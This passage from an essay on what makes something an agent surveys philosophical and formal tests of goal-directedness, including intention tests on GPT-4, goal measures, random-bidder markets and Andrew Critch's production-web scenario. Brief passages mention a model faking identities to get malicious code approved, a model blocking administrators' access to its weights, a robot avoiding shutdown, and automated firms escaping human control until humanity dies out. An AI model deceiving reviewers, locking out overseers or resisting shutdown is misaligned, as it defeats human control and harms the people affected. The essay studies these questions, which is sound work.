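The price-setter, seen from outside while it learns, is an agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition. It isn't an agent on the weak notion, because it only reads its rival's price and sends no messages, and it isn't a minimal agent, because its owner supplied the standard of profit. A warehouse robot that follows fixed rules and negotiates with other robots over which robot fetches which parcel is an agent on the weak notion. It isn't one for Floridi and Sanders, because its rules never change, and it isn't a minimal agent either. The bacterium is a minimal agent, but it doesn't communicate in anything like the software engineers' sense, and whether it is adaptive depends on how long we watch it and what we measure.

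The same definition of agency can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how it is interpreted. Wissuchek and Zschech take the third condition of minimal agency to require behaviour guided by goals. They combine it with the three conditions from 2004 and find that systems built on large models meet all four more fully than other kinds of AI. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca takes the same third condition to require that the system itself generate the norm, and existing AI systems arguably fail that requirement.

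A self-driving car reroutes to a charging station because its engineers decided that it shouldn't run out of power, though it may seem to be looking after itself. Figà-Talamanca instead replies that the software preserves the car, and preserves itself only by doing so. That isn't very convincing, because an animal's brain also survives only by keeping its body alive.

### Is an octopus's tentacle an agent?

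Figà-Talamanca has a better argument that the 2004 conditions for agency, which are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, count too many things as agents. Three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle itself works out where to bend, and it appears to store patterns of movement learned from experience. The tentacle therefore meets all three conditions, yet the octopus is what fetches the food. If a severed tentacle made exactly the same movement, there would be no mouth to bring the food to, and we might take the movement for a twitch. Figà-Talamanca concludes that an agent needs "functional unity", meaning that the same system sets its goals and pursues them. On this view, the software in a self-driving car is like the tentacle, because what it does counts as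 driving only in relation to someone who wants to get somewhere.

One could object that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of running the ship, yet a sailor certainly acts. Figà-Talamanca answers that we can recognise steering or calculating as intentional even when we watch one sailor alone, which is not true of a compass. By this standard, it is much harder to deny that language-model agents act than to deny that route planners do. Mythos 5, for example, created fake identities to get malicious code approved, and we can describe that without mentioning any user. The argument then rests on the requirement that goals be the system's own, which is open to the same objection about employees as Popa's version.

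Van Lier also thinks the definition is too broad, because it would count earthquakes as agents. This is a misreading, since earthquakes count as agents only under the bare notion that Floridi and Sanders reject before they state their conditions. Her own proposal, which draws on the philosopher Helen Steward, is that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, for example, but when, how fast and by what route are up to the animal. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea that a person's behaviour follows stable patterns from which the person can always depart. Those patterns depend on what kind of being the agent is, its history and its surroundings.

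The learning price-setter is a hard case for this idea. It follows a stable pattern, shaped by its history, and departs from it whenever a random number sends it to the other price. If that is enough for agency, a few lines of code can make an agent. If it isn't, because the program didn't settle the departure, we need to know what settling something involves. Van Lier doesn't claim to know whether anything is truly up to a system. She is willing to call it an agent if things appear to be up to it, which is a less demanding standard than the phrase "up to" suggests. She leaves the case of language models open, asking among other things whether they can decline to answer or settle anything unprompted. Today's models do refuse requests, and agents built on them take many steps between prompts, so they now show the behaviour she asked about, but whether the model settles anything in doing so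 is still disputed.

### Profiles instead of a threshold

Because so many thresholds for agency have been proposed, some philosophers prefer not to set one. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, and that insisting on a sharp line between agents and everything else hinders careful thinking about the ethics of technology. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. Each system then has a profile across these dimensions.

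The random bidder has some autonomy and can affect the world directly, since it buys things without asking anyone, but it scores nothing on the other three dimensions. The price-setter also has a narrow kind of goal-directedness. The forecaster has little direct impact because other people act on its forecasts. A language-model agent may score high on everything except acting for reasons, where its score depends on whether its stored plans and stated reasons count as real ones, which is disputed. The profile shows where that dispute lies, so two people who disagree about whether the system is an agent may still agree on four of the five dimensions.

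This does not make every disagreement easier to resolve. Someone who thinks an agent must act for reasons will not accept high scores on other dimensions as a substitute, and goal-directedness cannot be scored until there is a test for it. A system that scores high on more dimensions also does not necessarily have more influence. The traffic service whose forecasts draw drivers onto empty roads scores low on almost every dimension, yet it changes where people drive.

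## Goals as patterns that behaviour can show

Several researchers have tried to build a test for goal-directedness, and most of them start from the work of Daniel Dennett. He proposed that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if assuming it does lets us predict its behaviour better, or with much less effort, than we otherwise could. We need not find the goal inside the system or ask who put it there. On this view, many systems that people call goal-free do have goals, including some whose makers never thought of them as agents.

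### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials. From the design stance, we rely on its purpose, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

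*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Daniel Dennett's examples. Newton's physics directly predicts the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things. The paper's example of a game-playing computer is the neural network that picks moves in the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is six words long and predicts a great deal.

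On this view, it doesn't matter where a goal came from. If we can predict the learning price-setter's prices by assuming that it pursues profit, then it pursues profit, even though its owner chose profit as its standard.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a system both as a device, which responds to whatever it has just encountered, and as an agent, which takes the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional slips. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each description. If we start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

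> P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

One experiment compared two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle would be heading for one of the balloons, while as a device it would choose each move based only on its last move and what is in front of it. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description is about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device are over 200 million to one. A triangle that follows the walls is also a device by this calculation, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. An inefficient route does not rule out a goal, since one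 triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away and was still classed as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues also included a counterpart of the random bidder, a triangle that moves at random for 100 steps. They calculated a probability of 0.08 that it is an agent. The calculation compares only two explanations, agent and device, and both described the path poorly. Guessing that all four moves are equally likely gives a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, on the paper's logarithmic scale of improbability, where higher is worse. The device description scored 141.6 and the agent description 144.1. The random mover therefore shows neither pattern, and the 0.08 means only that the device description fit slightly better than the agent description.

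Kenton and colleagues think this approach has a more basic fault, because it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe does exactly what something that wanted to block it would do. They also point out that when a system has only two options, any description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can hardly shorten it.

### Changing the world and watching the system

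"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore head right.

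Now we change the mouse's environment and give it enough trials to notice. If we usually put the cheese on the left, the mouse should start heading left. If we make the ice so bad that the mouse slips more than half the time, it should head away from the cheese. The mouse passes the test if it adapts in these ways and fails if it always heads right.

Further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. Suppose we make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. We can also stop its movements from having any consequences. An agent would then have no reason to adapt to anything, so a mouse that still changed direction whenever we moved the cheese would merely be reacting to it. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such experiments reveal which variables in a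 system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. One demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change.

The random bidder fails the test because it would keep drawing bids at random even if the auction house changed its rules so that the lowest bid wins. If its owner rewrote it in response, the owner and the program together would pass. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, but designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

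A frozen forecaster also fails this test, but the result is less obvious for one that engineers keep retraining. Suppose that drivers begin to ignore a traffic service's forecasts. Traffic changes, so the data change, and the next version forecasts differently. The retrained forecaster would still follow every change in traffic if its forecasts never reached drivers, so it is not adapting in order to affect the roads. It would stop adapting only if its forecasts made no difference to its error score. By this test, the forecaster together with its training is an agent whose goal is a low error, and it has no goal concerning traffic. Kenton and colleagues similarly classify the "critic" in some reinforcement-learning systems, a component that predicts how much reward an action will bring, as an agent whose objective is accuracy.

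The learning price-setter passes the test more clearly. If customers become less sensitive to price, so that €1.75 starts to earn more than €1.70, the program switches to €1.75. If its owner disconnects the profit record, so that the program receives the same figure whatever it charges, nothing leads it to favour either price. Its goal is therefore profit. High prices across the market could matter to it only as a means to profit, and whether they do depends on whether the program learns how it affects the market.

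The test can also detect a goal that designers thought they had removed. Some researchers had suggested that a recommender system would be safer if it aimed at the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of at actual clicks, because it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that such models usually come from data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If the recommended content began to shift people's opinions differently, the predictions would change and so would the recommendations. By their test, the system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, although its objective refers only to predictions.

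The result depends on which variables the investigators include. If they leave profit out of their model of the price-setter, the procedure will instead identify something that affects profit, such as the number of litres sold, as the goal. The procedure also treats a person and a robot assistant with a single shared objective as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless bases its notion of "functional agency" on the definition in *Discovering Agents*, and distinguishes this notion from any claim about conscious experience.

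### Acting for the sake of an outcome

Most actions have several effects, and a system may act for the sake of only some of them. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be just as good for the agent. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start a fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

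In the formal version, π is the policy that the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, U is what the agent values and Y is a set of outcomes:

> expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′, with Y held as it would have been under π

The set Y must also be as small as possible. This condition handles people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. All three belong to the smallest set that makes keeping the money just as attractive, so she intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in the set.

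The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off on the way. It intends each of these because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The definition gives the answer most people would want, that Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Davidson's climber is a similar case, but it remains difficult because the climber knew whom he was holding.

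Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of what an action is for, rather than as a commitment to a future plan, which was Bratman's subject. An observer can then test for intention from outside by fixing an outcome in advance and watching whether the system changes its behaviour. They proved that this test agrees with their definition if the system always chooses optimally, whatever the circumstances, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

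A clear example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not been running to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

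The same test could be useful for the learning price-setter. Suppose we guarantee that the rival will charge €1.75 whatever happens. If the program was holding its own price at €1.75 to keep the rival's price up, that is no longer necessary, and we should expect it to undercut. If it keeps charging €1.75, the rival's high price was at most a side effect.

### Language models under test

A frozen game-playing program usually needs retraining before it can respond to a change in the world, but a language model can respond at once if the change is described in its prompt. Ward and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to try their test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

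In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and carried on if the user mentioned an apple. When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

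A third case was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it was in the same position as Louis. Or the added sentence may have changed how GPT-4 balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. Either could be right, and the same doubt applies to the ambulance case, because adding a sentence to guarantee an outcome also changes the question. These were a handful of demonstrations with a model that is now several generations old.

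Later work used larger samples and looked inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on navigating grids. In some grids a locked door blocked the route, and the model collected the key it needed in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model collected it in 17% of runs. This comes close to the test by Ward and colleagues, since removing the door guarantees the way through that the key was needed for, and the model then usually left the key alone. Its remaining tendency to go for the key is harder to explain as a means to anything. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the useless key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

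The researchers also trained a second, much smaller network to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the grid that the model seemed to represent. Many failures therefore look like the mistakes of a system that pursues a goal with an inaccurate map. But altering the activity in a single layer did not change what the model did, so we don't know whether the model uses the decoded map.

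Any such test requires some idea of what the system believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether beliefs help to predict models' choices in a limited range of decision problems. It found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. That makes it easier to tell, in a case like the explosives, whether a model had misunderstood its situation.

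### Goal-directedness in bits

None of these tests for agency or intention measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

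To predict behaviour from a goal, we also have to assume something about competence, since a clumsy mouse and a skilful one behave differently. The measure therefore covers every level of success that the system could reach. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level on average. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This gives a set of models of the system that assume the goal and a level of skill and nothing more, and the best-fitting one supplies the score:

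> MEG = max over m of E [ Σ ( log₂ m(d | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system can observe when it makes it, and n is the number of options. The term m(d | s) is the probability that model m assigns to the decision. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. (The paper uses natural logarithms. With base 2, the score is in bits.)

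Take a mouse that sees cheese on one side and can go towards it or away from it. Pure guesswork gives each move a probability of ½. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives that move a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 8 times in 10, the best model gives the two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is

> 0.8 × log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

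A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that always goes for the cheese scores 1 bit per choice, while one that refuses it two times in ten scores only 0.28, because the score measures evidence of a goal and the refusals weaken that evidence considerably. Over ten choices, the scores for these two mice add up to 10 bits and 2.8 bits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit per choice, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

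They tried the measure in a grid where a program has to reach a target without going over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the program's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even for a program that played perfectly, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

A random bidder that picks every permitted bid equally often scores 0 for any goal, even if it doubles the going price, so the measure doesn't show how much influence a system has. A price-setter that charges the more profitable of two prices nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits per decision for the goal of profit. But if the two prices are €1.70 and €1.75, and €1.75 is always more profitable, the same program also scores 0.53 bits for the goal of charging high prices. Its past behaviour can't distinguish the two goals. To do that,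 someone would have to make €1.70 more profitable and see which price the program charges. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and it is a mistake to treat the score as a property of the system.

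Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MEG than they seem. In a grid without cheese, wandering about is as good a strategy as any, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, because none can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That seems correct for a measure of evidence, since such a grid provides no evidence either way.

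Their point about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. They raise the same question about a language model that blocks administrators' access to its own weights. The competing descriptions all fit what the system has done so far and differ only in what they predict for situations nobody has tried. An investigator can test some of these, for instance by replacing the cheese with olives, but finer distinctions will always remain. The same is true of people, though. We rarely know whether a colleague wants coffee or just caffeine, and the difference matters only when she is offered another source of caffeine, such as tea.

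They also ask what happens when two mice want the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. Methods for handling such loops exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is an obstacle for studying pricing, because two sellers whose programs learn from each other create the same kind of loop. Kenton and colleagues' diagrams can contain several agents, but only on the assumption that each plays its best response to the others, which actual pricing programs may not do.

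These tests depend partly on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on the chosen frame. But observers cannot find whatever they like, because two people who agree on the options, the variables and the candidate goal will calculate the same score, and no choice of goal will give the random bidder a score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are stated openly, but they would rather put systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch how purposeful behaviour arises.

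### Every behaviour maximises something

If we can choose any goal we like, we can always find one that a system with fixed behaviour is pursuing. A program that submits the bids 12, 40 and 7 perfectly maximises the goal of submitting 12, 40 and 7. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative, because with enough freedom in choosing the goal, the model always counts as completely goal-directed. They propose considering only goals that concern outcomes in the world, not the system's own actions. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving complicated goals less weight, so that each additional bit needed to write down a goal halves its prior probability.

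In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generate many random goals, each of which rewards only a few situations. They then ask how much more likely a given behaviour is to result from pursuing one of these goals than from some less purposeful process. In toy worlds with ten possible states, the best clue was whether a program tended to stay where it was, which purposeful programs seldom did. They also tested Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, comparing versions that had received feedback on one word or word fragment per answer with versions that had received feedback on all of them. A classifier could largely tell these versions apart by their internal activity. The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces, but this alone doesn't show that the first kind produces a goal.

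Language models' goals are also hard to infer from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and so infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model we are unsure of both, and many combinations of drives and beliefs would produce the same behaviour. This is much less of a problem with a price-setter, because its owner can look up what it tracks, which is profit.

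### "As if" goals

Many people who accept these results will still object that a system can behave as if it had a goal without having one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection. It notes that people readily see intentions in very simple non-human things that move in the right way. On its reading of Dennett, the intentional stance is a strategy for explaining and predicting, and using it implies nothing about what a system is really like. Evidence that a language model has intentional states would therefore have to come from elsewhere.

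List reaches the opposite conclusion to Dennett's. If describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that it really is one. He adds that someone who looked only at the low-level algorithms would miss the system's capacities. One reason for doubt, he notes, is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which would make it hard to ascribe stable beliefs to it. This doubt is appropriate on his view, because experiments can settle it.

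The objection has more force against beliefs and intentions than against goals. A goal, in the sense of an outcome that behaviour aims at, requires neither a mind nor inner experience. When the price-setter changes its price because a different one has become more profitable, it really is adapting, whether or not anyone is watching. A defender of the standard theory of action can accept that the program has this kind of goal while denying that it intends anything.

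Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a stricter test that may satisfy some people who want more than good predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They ask whether we can interpret a system's internal states as consistent beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Suppose we interpret one state as the belief that rain is 30% likely, and the system then receives a sign of rain. Its next state must represent exactly the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. The system must also always take the best action given its beliefs and goal.

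Few real systems would pass, because the test requires exact updating and perfect choices. The price-setter probably fails, since trying the other price at random moments is seldom the best choice given its averages. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one of several possible definitions, and a version that allowed for approximation would be more useful. Even so, if a system did pass, its inner organisation would match the beliefs and goals ascribed to it. Someone who thinks that real goals require consciousness could still call these "as if" goals, but could no longer say they were only a convenient way to predict the system's behaviour.

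## Influence that comes from position and process

The fourth view of agency holds that a system's influence comes mainly from its position and the process it is part of. The best evidence for this view is a finding that two economists made partly by accident. A market of programs that bid at random can capture nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as a market of people trying to make money, even though each program scores zero for goal-directedness, whatever goal we propose for it.

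We can test this view by replacing a system in a market or institution with one that has different aims, or none, and keeping everything else the same. If the result hardly changes, the first system's aims don't explain it, and anyone who wants to understand or change the result should look at the rules, the competition or the number of people who depend on the system.

### A market of random bidders

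*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes three small markets that Sunder ran while teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Each had six buyers and six sellers. Every seller had a private cost for each unit it could sell, and every buyer had a private value for each unit it could buy. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. According to economic theory, the price should have settled between $82 and $86, where supply equalled demand.

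In the first market, the traders were mostly business students, and prices quickly settled close to that range. In the second, the students wrote programs that did the trading. Prices fluctuated more but reached the same range. For the third market, Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line trading program and ran twelve copies of it. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. The programs had no memory and did not learn.

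The limits on these random draws meant that no program could trade at a loss. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) calls this a budget constraint. Suppose a buyer values a unit at $10 and a seller's cost is $4. If they trade at $7, each gains $3. At $9, the buyer gains $1 and the seller $5. The total gain is $6 at any price between $4 and $10, so picking a price in that range at random does not reduce the total.

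Economists measure a market's efficiency by dividing its traders' total gains by the largest total they could have made. The random bidders achieved about 99%, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for errors in their software, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

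The market can still go wrong if the wrong people trade. If a second buyer, who values the unit at only $5, gets it instead of the first, the gain is $1 instead of $6. But the second buyer can trade only if it bids at least $4, the seller's cost, which happens in one draw out of five, compared with six out of ten for the first buyer. Buyers who value the good more tend to bid more, although none of them is trying to outbid anyone.

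A simple case shows how far this tendency goes. A seller with a cost of 0 has one unit to sell. One buyer values it at 1, and an unlimited crowd of other buyers each value it at v, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random up to their values, and the highest bid wins. In an unlimited crowd somebody will bid almost exactly v, so the best buyer wins only by bidding more than v, which has probability 1 − v. The expected gain is therefore

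> (1 − v) × 1 + v × v = 1 − v + v²

Expected efficiency is lowest, at 75%, when v is ½. If v is small, the crowd seldom wins, and if v is close to 1, little is lost when it does. Sunder reports the same minimum. If the seller instead gave the unit to somebody at random, efficiency could fall almost to zero. Letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81%.

### Which rule did the work?

Later researchers found that the result depended on a detail that Gode and Sunder had mentioned only as a simplification. After every trade, their software cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices, and the programs drew new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran 500 simulated sessions with 200 random traders, first with this rule and then without it. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50%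 without it. The best session without the rule was less efficient than the worst session with it.

Cancelling all offers after every trade matters because it gives traders more chances. Without this rule, each trader draws only one price per session, so a seller with a cost of $4 who happens to ask for $9.80 is stuck with that price. Nearly all the lost gains came from trades that never took place. The researchers also found that cancelling offers only some of the time could work about as well.

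This finding limits what Gode and Sunder showed, but it supports their main point, because the traders were equally random in both sets of sessions and only the rules differed. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that the rules affect how useful intelligence is. Traders that learn make the market much more efficient when it doesn't cancel old offers, but slightly less efficient when it does.

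Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, make the more damaging criticism that prices in the random markets don't converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53, against 1.70 with human traders and 1.74 with programs that learned from past trades which offers were likely to succeed. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random markets to a grain exchange where the first buyer pays $624, the next $371 and the third $736, and where prices vary about as much every day. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, had already found that even the average price can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric.

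Gjerstad and Shachat's second criticism is that the budget constraint, which stops buyers from bidding more than a unit is worth to them, is a piece of rational behaviour that Gode and Sunder built into the traders and then credited to the market. An auctioneer may reasonably stop a buyer with $50 from bidding more than $50, but has no reason to stop her from bidding $50 for something she values at $10, and usually can't know how much she values it. Without the constraint, the random traders did not reach efficient outcomes, since a buyer who values a unit at $5 might then buy it from a seller whose cost is $9.

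They are right about this, and Sunder now says the market needs a weak pursuit of self-interest, including the judgement to avoid losses. But the program doesn't have to exercise that judgement. If a trader values a unit at $10 and sets that as the program's upper limit, the limit reflects what she wants, while the program still has no preference between paying $2 and paying $9. So a random bidder doesn't need a goal, but a market of random bidders works well only if somebody has set their limits sensibly.

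It is less clear how much of this carries over to real markets. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a model of random orders on London Stock Exchange data, reasoning that a market's constraints may sometimes matter more than its traders' strategies. Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, accept that models of random traders can reproduce the general patterns of financial markets, but deny that these models can predict the actual numbers.

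### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has applied similar reasoning to whole economies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

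His main example is a story about what he calls the production web. Software companies develop an AI system that can manage a business. Firms that adopt it make decisions faster, and those that don't fall behind, so software soon replaces most managers. The automated firms trade mainly with one another and no longer need human workers. They also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

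Critch then varies the story so that the software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same, because in every version firms that automate more outcompete firms that automate less. He thinks we can describe such a disaster either as the combined result of many agents' actions or as the result of competitive pressure, and that the two descriptions are compatible, like chemistry and biology. The first suggests giving each system better preferences, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He considers both necessary. He also notes that such processes can be good, and supports proposals to make regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

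Other AI safety researchers objected that properly aligned systems, meaning systems that try to do what their owners want, would not take part in this way. An aligned manager would also automate and trade efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes being able to breathe. It would warn the board if the company was heading for disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity. On this reading, the systems in the story have the wrong goals, and competition only explains how they spread.

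Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated manager at first consults the board regularly. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the manager to stop holding them, even though the manager warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none can safely do so alone. Critch added that even 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is fair if small departures from the owners' wishes build up, but not if somebody corrects them along the way.

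The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a disadvantage firms would face if they looked after human beings. Critch accepted that doing so would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that firms that ignored people could gain a decisive lead early on. If so, good intentions in most firms would not be enough to protect people, but if the advantage is small, aligned firms could survive and keep serving them. The story can't show how large the advantage would be, because its outcome is invented.

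The objection also shows that a process can continue when its agents are replaced and still depend on what those agents want. The walkers can change places, but they will stop walking if they all lose their appetite. Similarly, the market of random bidders still works if we replace any trader with another that avoids losses, but not if we replace them with traders that accept losses.

### What a firm could change

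Position already makes a large difference to a system's influence. A traffic forecaster running on a researcher's laptop has no effect on the roads. If a company installs the same program, with the same parameters, in a million cars, its forecasts can empty one road and fill another, even though its aims haven't changed.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this kind of influence. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that it could cause in its users by changing its algorithm:

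> P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E [ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here f is an algorithm that the firm could use, N is the number of users, and the sum covers every user u. The term z(u) describes what the user does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do under algorithm f. The distance between them, dist, can be any suitable measure of change, and E averages over chance. (Strictly, P is a least upper bound, in case no single algorithm reaches the maximum.)

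Suppose a video service has four users, who now watch 10, 20, 0 and 30 minutes of political videos a day. Under one alternative algorithm, they would watch 40, 10, 0 and 30 minutes. Increases and decreases both count as change, so the changes are 30, 10, 0 and 0 minutes, an average of 10. Under a second alternative, they would watch 5, 15, 0 and 20 minutes, an average change of 5. If these are the only alternatives, the firm's performative power over political viewing is the larger of the two averages, 10 minutes.

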